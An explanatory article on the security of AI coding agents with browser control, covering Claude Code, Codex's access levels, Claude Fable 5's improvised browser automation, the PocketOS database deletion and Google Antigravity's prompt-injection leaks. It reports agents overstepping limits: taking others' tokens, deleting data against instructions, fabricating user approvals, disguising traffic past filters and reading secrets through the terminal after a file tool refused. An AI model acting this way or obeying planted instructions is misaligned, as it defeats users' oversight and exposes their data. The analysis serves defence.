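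Claude Code also refuses to upload a file that the session isn't allowed to read, or one with several hard links, which are extra names for the same file. Anthropic doesn't explain the rule on hard links, but without it a second, harmless-looking name could let a key file pass the check on file names. That check would still miss a password saved in `notes.txt`, and it doesn't cover text that Claude types into a form. In auto mode, the classifier is supposed to stop sensitive data from leaving in these ways.

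### What a user agrees to by approving a plan

Approving a plan seems like a sensible compromise between approving every click, which is tedious, and letting the agent act without approval, which is risky. The user reads what the agent intends to do, agrees once and lets it work. Both Claude Code and the extension have offered this, but the approval means something different in each.

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files, explores the project and proposes changes, but can't edit the source code until the user approves. This block doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user has made the bypass setting available. In the browser, Claude Code asks before Claude opens a new tab or records an animation. It skips these prompts in terminal sessions where the bypass setting is available and Claude Code isn't fetching feature flags, which Anthropic uses to turn functions on and off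 remotely.

Approving the plan ends plan mode. The first option is normally to continue in auto mode, where the classifier reviews the actions that follow. The user has agreed to a direction for the work, but the plan doesn't become a list of permitted sites or actions.

The extension's plan is supposed to be stricter. It names the websites Claude will use and outlines its approach. Anthropic introduced it as "Follow a plan" on 24 November 2025 and promised in its *Claude in Chrome release notes* that Claude would work independently "within those approved boundaries". Anthropic still assures users in its guide that Claude will use only the listed websites and won't depart from the plan without asking.

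Zenity Labs asked Claude to summarise the open page with "Ask before acting" switched on. Claude proposed a simple plan but later went to Wikipedia, which the plan had not mentioned. No attack prompted the extra step, and it was harmless. Zenity Labs published only this one case, which does not show how often Claude departs from its plans. The test dates from around the end of 2025. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, was already passing on Zenity's warnings on 7 January. Anthropic may have tightened the control since.

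The case still matters because prompting the user about steps outside the plan depended at least partly on Claude recognising that it was leaving the plan, which is unreliable when a malicious page may be misleading the model. Claude wrote the plan with a tool named `update_plan`, listing the intended steps and the domains it expected to visit. For a step outside the plan, Claude was meant to call the tool again, which brought up a new prompt for the user. If it didn't call the tool, the user saw no prompt.

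Software could enforce the list of sites without relying on the model, by comparing each new address with the approved domains. Enforcing the planned approach is much harder, because an approved site can allow actions the plan doesn't include. For example, a user who approves a plan to summarise this week's email also approves the mail site, where Claude could send or delete messages. Claude also writes the plan before reading the emails, so the user can't know what instructions the emails may contain.

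Zenity Labs thinks plans are generally a good idea, but expects people to tire of approving a new one at the start of every interaction and switch to the setting without prompts. Anthropic has since left plans out of the current side panel, and only the older "classic" version still has them. A user who chooses manual approval in the current panel gets a prompt before each action unless they allow the whole website.

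## OpenAI's Codex: three levels of browser access

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started with much less browser access than Claude Code. Its first browser ran inside the Codex desktop app and couldn't sign in to anything. It was released on 16 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026). An extension for the user's own Chrome followed on 7 May, according to a launch post reproduced on longform.social. On 12 June OpenAI announced a developer mode that gives Codex access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), according to Neowin's *OpenAI is making Codex more useful in Chrome and the cloud* (2026).

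Developer mode adds tools to both browsers and isn't a browser itself. With later changes included, the three levels look like this:

| Level | What the agent can read | What it can change | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-app browser | Pages it opens, including accounts the user signs in to there | Anything it can change by clicking and typing | Each new website |
| Chrome extension | Sites where the user's everyday Chrome is signed in, and browsing history on request | The same, but in the user's existing accounts | Chrome's permissions at installation, each new website, each use of history |
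| Developer mode | Also console output, network traffic and performance data | Also the page itself, through scripts | One setting, off by default |

According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, Codex has been one view inside the ChatGPT desktop app since July. So OpenAI now often writes "ChatGPT" where it used to write "Codex".

### The in-app browser

Suppose a developer is building a settings page, and on a narrow screen the row of buttons at the bottom sticks out past the edge. The page runs on the developer's own machine and needs no login. Codex asks to use the site, opens the page, takes a screenshot and runs a short script that compares the width of the row with the width of its contents:

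```
() => {
  const row = document.querySelector(".buttons");
  return [row.clientWidth, row.scrollWidth];
}
```

The script returns `[360, 452]`, so the contents are 92 pixels too wide. Codex edits the stylesheet, reloads the page and measures again. The developer can also select the row in the browser and attach a comment to show Codex which element to fix.

OpenAI built the in-app browser for this work. According to the May version of OpenAI's guide *In-app browser*, Codex could click, type, take screenshots, download a page's assets and run "read-only page inspection JavaScript". The browser had no cookies, extensions or sign-in, so an agent hijacked by a malicious page could not misuse the user's accounts through the browser, although it could still edit the project's files.

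That protection is now weaker, because by July the browser supported sign-in, autofill, password management and extensions, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It still keeps its own browser state, so the user's Chrome logins don't carry over. But Tienkaiev (2026), in *A persistent browser for Codex*, describes signing in once and letting Codex work in that browser across tasks. The accounts a hijacked agent could reach therefore depend on which sites the user has already signed in to there, as with the dedicated profile of Google's server.

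In August OpenAI also documented site tools, which let a website offer ChatGPT its own functions for tasks such as editing a document or updating a shopping cart. They work only in the in-app browser, not in Chrome, and they use the signed-in session. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns of "novel risks including data exfiltration and prompt injection". ChatGPT discovers the tools automatically if the account has access to them, though users can turn them off. Google leaves similar features off by default in its own server. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reviews each call, and the data it would send, before making it.

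### What "read-only" can mean

The script that measured the buttons looks like a clear case of reading, since it sets no value and presses nothing. JavaScript doesn't always separate reading from acting so neatly. A programmer can give an object a getter, which is a function that runs whenever a script reads a particular property:

```
const account = {
  get balance() {
    fetch("/refresh-balance", { method: "POST" });
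    return 250;
  }
};
```

The getter behind `account.balance` sends a request to the server, with the session cookie if the user is signed in, even though a script containing only that expression appears just to read a number. Getters have ordinary uses, such as loading data only when needed, but a hostile page could deliberately use one to trigger a request. The browser's own `clientWidth` and `scrollWidth` are also getters, and reading them may make the browser recalculate the layout, which is harmless.

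The protection "read-only" gives the user therefore depends on what enforces it. If OpenAI only instructs the model to write scripts that read, nothing stops a script that also makes changes. Software could scan each script for assignments and function calls before running it, but `account.balance` would pass even if reading that property ran code that changed something.

Another option is to run the script in an isolated environment, as browsers do with extensions' scripts. The script could then read the DOM without triggering getters that the page's own code defines, but it couldn't read the page's variables, which developers often want to check. Chrome could instead check for side effects while the script runs. CDP's command for running JavaScript has an experimental option, `throwOnSideEffect`, that stops a script if Chrome can't rule them out. This would catch the getter above but would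 also stop some harmless scripts.

OpenAI doesn't explain in its guide which method it uses, if any of these.

The restriction probably matters less than its name suggests, because Codex can submit a form without a script by clicking and typing in the same browser. Even a script that changes nothing can copy a private message into the model's context.

### The Chrome extension and approval by host

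Now suppose the buttons overflow for only one customer, whose long company name stretches the row, and the developer has to sign in to see the problem. In May, this required the Chrome extension. Today the developer could sign in through the in-app browser, which would expose only that account to Codex rather than everything in Chrome. The extension is still useful if the login is complicated or the problem appears only when another extension is running.

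At installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension use the page debugger, read and change data on all websites, and read browsing history from all the user's signed-in devices. Codex itself sets narrower limits. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks by default before interacting with each new website, which it identifies by host, such as `example.com`. In June the user could allow the host for the current chat, always allow it, or decline.

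Always-allowed hosts go on an allow list, and Codex can use them without asking. A block list holds the hosts Codex shouldn't use at all. If a host is taken off either list, Codex asks again before using it, so unblocking a site doesn't approve it.

In the example, the developer allows the company's test site for one chat. Codex can then measure the buttons and press them. The approval covers both reading and changing the site, whether the developer is signed in to a test account or an administrator's, and OpenAI tells users to check which account is active before they agree. A host is also broader than an origin because it leaves out the port. If Codex applies the term literally, allowing `localhost` for one project also allows every other web server running on the developer's machine.

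ChatGPT is also supposed to ask for confirmation before it shares personal information, buys something, deletes data, changes account permissions or sends a message. For sensitive information, it asks immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the site. These confirmations cover much of what host approval does not, provided that ChatGPT identifies the action as sensitive. That is easy when the action is deleting a customer, but harder when it is saving a settings page, which could be trivial or could change who receives the company's invoices.

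In its guide to the extension, OpenAI puts the label "Elevated Risk" on two kinds of access:

- **Always allow browser content** stops Codex from asking before it uses any website.
- **Browser history** can reveal internal addresses, search terms and activity on the user's other devices. A malicious page could also trick Codex into copying these somewhere. Codex asks for history each time, and the user can't grant it permanently.

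The stricter rule for browsing history is odd, because a user can permanently stop Codex from asking before it opens a mailbox, where it could do more damage than by reading a list of visited pages. In *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI also uses the label outside the browser, for the network access of Codex's commands.

OpenAI promises on the Chrome Web Store that ChatGPT will always ask before downloading or uploading files. To upload a file from the computer, the user must also turn on a setting in Chrome.

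On 15 October OpenAI made the extension available for ordinary ChatGPT tasks. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Chat mode that reads open tabs and a Work mode that acts in them. In Chat mode, users can ask about a page without letting the agent click on it, though the page's contents still go to OpenAI.

### Developer mode

With the buttons fixed, the developer notices that the settings page takes eight seconds to load. A screenshot shows only a spinning wheel. An inspection script could identify the slow request, but not what the server sent back. With developer mode on, Codex can read the response. In this invented case, the server sends every invoice since 2019 although the page shows only the last three, so Codex changes the server's code to send only those three.

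Codex has now also read several years of invoices that the page never displayed. OpenAI keeps no separate full record of what Codex does in Chrome, but it stores the page text, tool calls and other browser activity that enter Codex's context.

In a test on 16 June, described in *I observed ChatGPT Web's DOM, communications, and API responses*, Nishimura (2026) had Codex post one short message in a signed-in ChatGPT tab and record what happened. Codex counted 163 network requests. The reply appeared on the screen as two words, but the full response stream that Codex retrieved was 24,750 characters long. Another response contained a short-lived token, which Nishimura chose not to save. Nishimura warns that in a signed-in session the agent can retrieve sensitive values that never appear on the screen.

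Codex also used CDP to install code that stayed in the page and recorded 37 DOM changes. It wrote a message to the console the same way. The read-only limit evidently doesn't apply to scripts sent through CDP. In the overflow example, Codex could try a new style rule on the signed-in page before editing the source, much as Google's server can.

According to Vaughan (2026), who writes a site about Codex, the user turns all this on with one setting, "Enable full CDP access", added in version 26.609 of the app. Nishimura describes no prompt for individual CDP commands. TestingCatalog reported in June that organisations could disable the mode and that it wasn't available in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland at launch. The mode was also slow and sometimes needed a restart.

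### Whether users will keep to the narrow levels

Most of the settings-page work needed neither the developer's Chrome nor CDP, which is why separate levels of access are useful. If a page had hijacked Codex during the first repair, it could not have reached the developer's mail or customer records through the in-app browser. OpenAI therefore tells developers to try the in-app browser first for local and public pages.

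Jason Liu, an engineer at OpenAI, ranks the options in the same way in a guide summarised in Huxiu's *洗个澡功夫，Codex 替我跟售后把退款要了回来* (2026). He adds Computer Use as the option with the broadest access, which lets Codex operate desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. AI Radar's *Codex 操控电脑的三种方式*, which appears to reproduce Liu's text, advises letting the agent research and draft on its own but reviewing its work before it sends, publishes or buys anything.

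But a developer may turn on the widest setting to get through one awkward task and never turn it off. OpenAI's guides give no figures on how often this happens, so neither side has much evidence. After someone stole a parcel Liu had ordered, he told Codex to check a customer-service chat every five minutes and try to get a refund, then went to take a shower. Codex had the refund when he came back. According to Huxiu, it used Computer Use. OpenAI advises having a person present when that feature is used for tasks involving money. Nothing went wrong, and one refund proves little, but if an OpenAI engineer is comfortable leaving Codex unattended, many users will be too.

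Wide access has also become easier to choose. In OpenAI's June guide, users had to find a setting to allow every website. By October, the choices were to allow access once, allow the site or allow all sites, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026). A user who is tired of prompts now seems to be offered the riskiest option each time. Codex can also switch between the in-app browser and Chrome as a task requires, so the user doesn't always choose the level of access. The site prompt would alert the user to the switch, unless they always allow that host.

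Giving the agent a separate Chrome profile, which Anthropic also suggests for Claude, avoids much of the problem. *The Codex Chrome Extension* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends that teams do this and leave the always-allow setting off. Tienkaiev complains that OpenAI offers no convenient option between the in-app browser's single profile and the user's everyday one. For example, a tester can't sign in as an administrator and an ordinary member side by side without extra set-up. Tienkaiev sells a browser that allows this, but the limitation is real for anyone testing user permissions.

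Administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can set site rules that users can't override, and any company can use Chrome's extension policy to keep the extension off its payroll or banking sites. According to Digital Matters, however, OpenAI's site policies don't apply when ChatGPT operates a browser through Computer Use, so a company that wants to keep ChatGPT off its payroll site has to restrict Computer Use as well.

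## Claude Fable 5 and browser control that nobody asked for

OpenAI's three levels and Claude Code's browser settings limit the browser tools that a company gives its agent. An agent that can run commands on the computer can still find another way to control a browser, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026, two days after Anthropic released it.

### The scrollbar

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was working on an add-on for Datasette, his open-source tool for exploring data, when he noticed an unwanted horizontal scrollbar under an empty text box (Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*). He gave Claude Code a screenshot and asked it to look at the project's dependencies, the other software it relies on, to help find the cause. Then he left the computer to deal with something at home.

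When Willison came back a few minutes later, his everyday Firefox was opening a window and going to the dialog that contained the text box. Safari opened soon after. He hadn't asked for any browser automation, and he was fairly sure that Claude Code couldn't press keys or move the mouse in those windows. He relied largely on a report he had the model write afterwards to piece together what had happened.

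The model had begun with a standard method. It worked out how to run Datasette on Willison's machine and opened it in Playwright, a library that developers use to control test browsers. It tried Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and even changed a Mac setting so that the test version of Chrome would always show scrollbars. (It changed the setting back later.) None of this reproduced the fault, so it moved on to the browsers Willison actually used, where it had no tools and had to make its own:

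1. **Seeing the window.** The Mac refused to let a script look up the Firefox window, because the script lacked the necessary permission. Claude instead wrote a few lines of Python that listed the windows on the screen and picked one by its title. It then used the Mac's own screenshot command to capture that window. In Safari, it photographed a test page it had written, with four versions of the text box under different style rules.

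2. **Opening the dialog.** The dialog appears only after a click or a press of the "/" key. Claude edited the templates from which the local copy of Datasette builds its pages, adding a script that simulated the key press 1.2 seconds after the page loaded.

3. **Measuring the text box.** A second script in the template found the text box and read its `scrollWidth` and `clientWidth`, the same measurements as in the Codex example above.

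4. **Getting the numbers out.** A script in a page can't normally save a file where an agent can read it. Claude wrote a small web server that ran on the same machine. The page sent its measurements to the server, the server wrote them to a file, and Claude read the file. Since the page and the server had different origins, the server also sent headers telling the browser to allow the exchange.

Then one of Fable 5's safeguards switched the session to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Willison couldn't see why. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports Fable 5's abilities and tested behaviour, lists cybersecurity and biology among the topics that can trigger a switch. Opus had the full transcript and kept using Fable's methods. It soon found a fix of two lines of CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, and confirmed that it worked by trying it in the page. At full prices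 the session would have cost about $12.

### Why leaving out the browser tool didn't help

Claude had used a command line, a text editor and Python to build rough versions of the main tools in Google's server. Willison concludes that a coding agent can do anything its user can do by typing commands into a terminal.

Unlike a real bridge, the home-made one let Claude run scripts only in pages whose source it could edit, and the same-origin policy would have kept those scripts from reading Willison's mail. But an agent that can open any address in the user's everyday browser and take a screenshot of the window could read a signed-in mailbox without a script. Willison doesn't report Claude doing this in the session, but he jokes that one of its screenshots shows how many tabs he had open, so Claude evidently captured more of his browser than the test page.

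Keeping the Claude in Chrome extension switched off is therefore still sensible, but it isn't a security boundary if the agent has an unrestricted command line. A sandbox that blocks access to the desktop and the user's files would provide that boundary. Willison thinks people should already be running coding agents in sandboxes, and that their failure to do so is a leading candidate to cause a disaster. However, the fault in this case didn't appear in the test browsers, so a sandboxed agent without access to the real Safari might never have found it.

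Anthropic warns in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that a model without a terminal may instead run code through the browser's console or through bookmarks that contain JavaScript. Instructions don't reliably prevent this either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, testers told that model to use only the on-screen controls of web applications, but when the controls were broken, it frequently ran JavaScript or used programming interfaces that the application had exposed by accident.

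### Overeager actions inside Anthropic

Willison's session did no harm, but Anthropic's own engineers have had worse experiences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of them from the company's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches, the shared copies of separate lines of work on a project. In an example adapted from the log, the user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token, which works much like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a production database, meaning one in real use.

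The system cards add more cases from internal use. Opus 4.6 had to submit a code change on GitHub but wasn't signed in. It found and used a token it knew belonged to someone else instead of asking the user to sign in. Another time, it used a Slack token to post in a public channel from its user's account. It also shut down all of a user's processes because it thought one of its own was broken, and it destroyed a user's existing changes while working in a code repository.

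Some later cases involve false claims about what the user wanted. Mythos 5, which is the same model as the Fable 5 in Willison's session but with fewer safeguards, invented a message in which the user confirmed a change to an experiment, and then made the change. When a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a quotation that the user had never written.

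That last case is a problem for approval prompts in general, because a check that relies on the agent's report of what the user said provides little protection. The approval has to reach the software directly from the user.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor, a third-party coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it, using a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

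The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, where its credentials didn't work. *AI Agent Production Disasters*, a catalogue of such failures, reports that the agent searched the code for other credentials and found a powerful Railway token. Chandler (2026) notes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked.

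Railway's chief executive helped restore data, but a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Most of the public account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' failings. The basic facts reflect poorly on PocketOS too, since a powerful token was stored where a coding agent could find it. Railway also let one call delete both the data and the backups.

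Much of the coverage dwelt on the agent's confession, which Tom's Guide quoted in its headline, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model produced a plausible explanation after the fact, when Crane asked for one. The agent's search for a token and its call to Railway are better evidence.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the development platform Replit reportedly wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

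Neither agent needed a browser, but the PocketOS agent had to look for a credential, which would have been unnecessary in a signed-in browser.

### Four causes of dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. A misaligned model typically pursues a goal of its own.

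When it published this list, Anthropic said it didn't see misalignment in practice. It has since reconsidered how it describes some of its models' behaviour. In a new assessment, it examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records.

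Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. It now calls the behaviour misaligned, on the grounds that the models acted recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task.

The incidents could be sorted like this:

| Incident | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's scrollbar | Overeagerness, in a mild form | Claude went well beyond reading dependencies, but to solve the problem he had set |
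| Remote branches, uploaded token, attempted migrations | Overeagerness | Anthropic attributes all three to unwanted initiative |
| Other people's tokens, all processes shut down | Overeagerness | The agent chose a drastic way round an obstacle |
| User's existing changes destroyed | Honest mistake | The loss was a side effect |
| Invented approvals | Overeagerness | The aim was still to finish the user's task |
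| PocketOS | Overeagerness | The agent used a token it had found and ignored a ban on destructive commands |
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Misaligned model | Anthropic's later judgement, though the models had no separate goal |

Several of these are debatable. PocketOS also involved a mistake if the agent thought it was deleting something in staging. But the agent had no permission to delete anything, so the deletion would have been a breach even if it had guessed correctly.

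The invented approvals are harder to classify. "Overeager" seems too mild a word for an assistant that fabricates its user's consent. Anthropic justifies the label by saying that its monitoring found no hidden goal and no long-term attempt to evade oversight, but the same is true of the break-ins, which it now calls misaligned. The distinction between overeagerness and misalignment seems to depend partly on how much harm the agent will do to finish the job.

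Willison worries most about prompt injection, which was not involved in any of these incidents. He thinks Fable's intelligence probably makes it more suspicious of malicious instructions. But if an attacker did get through, Fable would apply the same resourcefulness to the attacker's goals.

### Useful persistence or a breach of scope

There is a good case for what Claude did in Willison's session. The obvious tests had failed and Willison was away, so stopping there would have left him with a guess or a question. Claude found the problem while working on his own machine, without touching anyone else's data. He could undo its edits to the templates, and he was fascinated as well as alarmed.

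But he had asked it to look at dependencies and hadn't invited it to use his desktop. A developer with confidential documents open might have been less comfortable with a program that lists windows and takes screenshots. The Mac also blocked a script from inspecting Firefox, which was a minor permission check, but Claude treated the block as another technical problem.

Persistence helps an agent get past faults, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a limit that somebody set on purpose, and both often appear to the agent as error messages. Fable 5.1, for instance, rewrote a command so that a malfunctioning security check wouldn't recognise it, even though the check was still a deliberate limit.

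Models sometimes cross such limits on purpose. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, the rules forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked the address the model was trying to reach. The model then disguised the address to get it past the filter, but described this step as checking whether the network was reachable. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the step as a deliberate bypass. Anthropic cautions that this tool can produce made-up descriptions.

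Willison's session probably ended well more because Claude had a local test copy to work on than because it showed restraint. The PocketOS agent also started in a test environment and looked for another way when its first approach failed, but the alternative it found was a token for the live system.

### How often it happens

The published rates range from under one in ten thousand to every attempt. Much of the difference comes from whether the agent meets an obstacle.

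The lowest figures come from Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use and its test runs. For both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found the models circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single model replies). If each reply independently carried a 0.01% risk, a long coding session of 200 replies would have about a 2% chance of at least one circumvention. The true rate may be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher, since the monitor can miss cases.

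Anthropic also tested destructive actions more directly, by taking real Claude Code sessions in which a model had done damage, cutting them off just before the damage, and letting different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Opus 4.8 and about as often as Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Its damage also tended to be wider, reaching shared databases and not just local code. Anthropic calls such behaviour rare, with 1–2% of sessions flagged, but doesn't make clear whether these are test runs or ordinary sessions. If they are ordinary sessions, a company whose staff run thousands of them could have dozens flagged.

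Newer models did better on another test, which measured destructive actions on production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

The rate was highest on tasks that began at a login screen with no password supplied. All the production Claude models that Anthropic tested tried to get past the screen in every run, usually by guessing common passwords. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, made more serious attempts to hack the test machine in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behavior to its own training, where some computer tasks had accidentally rewarded models for logging in by guessing. About half of its computer-use training tasks either encouraged such shortcuts or left them possible, and Anthropic has temporarily removed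 these tasks from future training.

The login test involves agents that operate a screen, so it is closer to browser work than the coding figures are. Its results also suggest that an agent will behave well for thousands of replies and then misbehave predictably when it gets stuck. A developer who supplies a working test account removes one common reason for an agent to look for a different account.

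OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. That is a large improvement, but Astra was still flagged in the simulation, which resembles everyday coding more closely than the impossible task does.

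Transformer points out that Astra is also unusually good at recognising tests, and it may behave better when its situation looks like one. Willison's machine had real browsers with many open tabs, so it would have been hard to mistake for a test.

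## Google Antigravity: a web page that made a coding agent leak secrets

In November 2025, instructions hidden in a web page made an agent in Google's Antigravity leak the keys to a cloud account. Like Claude Fable 5 when it repaired the scrollbar on Willison's machine, the agent found a way around a block. Nobody lost anything, because the page was a security company's demonstration. The attack used the browser only to send data out, so the browser didn't need to be signed in to any of the user's accounts.

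### An editor with a terminal and a browser

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built on Microsoft's VS Code, on 18 November 2025, together with its Gemini 3 Pro model. According to *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, Antigravity grew out of Windsurf, an earlier AI editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion.

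Antigravity's agent can read and edit a project's files, run commands in a terminal and start a browser subagent, a second agent that operates Chrome. The subagent mainly opens the application under development and checks that it works. Google DeepMind's *Antigravity Browser Extension* (2025), the store page for the extension that lets the subagent operate Chrome, tells users to install it only in a Chrome profile reserved for Antigravity. With that setup, the subagent doesn't share the logins of the user's everyday browser, whereas Claude Code does.

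The agent can also produce "artifacts", such as plans, screenshots and browser recordings, as proof of its work. In its introductory guide, Google presents them as the answer to a "trust gap", since a developer would otherwise have to read the code to know whether a bug was fixed. But a screenshot of a working page wouldn't show that the agent had also sent a key to a stranger.

### PromptArmor's demonstration

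A week after the launch, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described the attack. PromptArmor, which monitors security risks in companies' AI products, imagined a developer who wanted to connect an application to an Oracle accounting service and gave the agent a link to a guide found online. The guide contained instructions in print too small for a person to notice, and the agent treated them as part of the task. It collected parts of the project's code and the developer's Amazon cloud credentials, and the browser subagent sent both to a site where the attacker could read them.

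PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommends during set-up, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. The attack worked only if the user had turned on the browser tools, but these are one of the main reasons to use the product, and PromptArmor found three other ways to leak data without them. PromptArmor doesn't report how often the attack worked, so the demonstration shows that such a leak was possible but not how likely it was.

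### Why the combination matters

In ordinary use, a coding agent needs the project's code, and often its keys, to run the program it is working on. It reads documentation, forum answers and other people's code, as developers do, and sends requests to the internet, for instance to download a library or open a page.

An agent can leak secrets when it has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. A stranger who can put text on a page that the agent will read may then be able to obtain a developer's secrets without access to the developer's computer. Without private data, the agent has nothing to leak, and without a way to send data out, it can't deliver what it finds. If it reads only text its user trusts, an outsider has no easy way to hijack it. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers,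 also used the term when they discussed the attack.

One of them quoted a similar rule from Meta, the "Rule of Two". Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

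An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The last property is broader than Willison's version, because an agent that can't send data anywhere may still be able to delete it. Antigravity had all three properties, and by default the agent decided how much supervision it needed.

Following the rule can limit what an agent does, but it is possible. One commenter's employer provides several AI coding tools that can't reach the internet, with the documentation stored next to the code, and staff find them very useful. Another commenter called the trifecta a bad model because it implies that careful engineering can solve the problem, when a language model is more like a clever but extremely naive employee. That may be right about the language model, but the employer's arrangement works even if the agent is fooled, because the agent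 has nowhere to send the data. An Antigravity subagent limited to the page under test could still check its own work, but the agent would need another source for the Oracle guide.

### The file rule and the terminal

The developer in the demonstration kept the keys in a `.env` file, as many do. To protect such files, Antigravity by default bars the agent from opening anything listed in `.gitignore`, which tells version control what to leave out of the shared code. Developers list `.env` there to avoid publishing their keys.

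The agent's file-reading tool refused to open the file, so the agent used a terminal command to print the contents. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reasoning log, in which the agent noted that a command might succeed because it operates "at the shell level".

The rule restricted only the file-reading tool. The terminal ran under the developer's account, which had permission to read the file. *Forced Descent* (2025), by Mindgard, another AI security company, describes a similar gap. A setting that should have kept the agent from writing outside the project's folder apparently had no effect on the tool Mindgard used in its attack.

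A commenter on Hacker News asked why Google hadn't given the agent a few tools for reading, searching and editing, all blocked from opening secret files, instead of a terminal. Someone replied that agents are far more useful if they can run the code they write. That code could also read the secret file, so blocking the command that printed it wouldn't help much. As with Willison's browsers, the protection has to come from outside the agent, in this case from a sandbox that doesn't contain the file.

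Antigravity also had an allowlist of sites that the browser could open without asking the user. Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* says that the browser asks before opening any other site, and that Google separately blocks addresses it knows to be malicious. But the default allowlist included a public service that developers use to record and test web requests. Anyone can create an address there and read whatever is sent to it, as PromptArmor did. If that entry had been removed, the browser would have asked the user before sending the data. The service was apparently still on the list in March 2026, according to Agentpedia, a secondary source that cites research by the security firm FireTail.

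### What Google counted as a bug

Google listed two known issues on a public page for Antigravity, where prompt injection could make the agent leak data or run commands. It admitted there that the agent is "cautious in accessing sensitive files" but "there's no enforcement". Google's reward programme pays only for the first report of a flaw, so researchers who reported a known issue got nothing. Willison mentions one who reported a leak through images in the agent's chat and was told this was intended behaviour. Embrace The Red had reported similar leaks to Windsurf in May 2025, six months before Antigravity came out.

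On 25 November Google widened the entry on data leaks from leaks through formatted text in the chat to leaks through "multiple vectors", including the agent's tools. Mindgard, which had a report open at the time, objected that Google had made the change without telling anyone.

Even the wider entry may not have covered PromptArmor's attack. According to Willison, the page listed attacks through the browser agent as known issues that Google was working to fix. But the text that Mindgard reproduces excludes the browser agent from the page's scope, and a copy of the text is better evidence than a summary. PromptArmor published without first reporting the flaw privately, reasoning that Google already knew about the risk. Google did know about the risk of data leaks in general, but perhaps not about leaks through the browser agent.

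Mindgard reported a different flaw, which let a malicious project leave behind a command that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user had reinstalled the program. The attack worked in the most restrictive mode. Google closed the report within two days as a known issue, then reopened it when Mindgard protested and passed it to the product team. Google initially judged the flaw not severe enough for a reward.

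Google generally seems to have treated an attack as a bug if it worked despite strict settings and as a known risk if it needed the default ones. In the entry on running commands, Google asked for reports only from users who had turned off automatic commands, and *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) still quoted that condition in March. Pillar Security found a flaw that met the condition, since it let an attacker run code even in Secure Mode, the setting for cautious users. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it by 28 February and paid a reward.

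### A leak that the user approved

In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026), written for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, showed that a web page could still make Antigravity leak a key. The page looked empty, but a part that browsers don't display on the page contained instructions that presented the theft as a repair.

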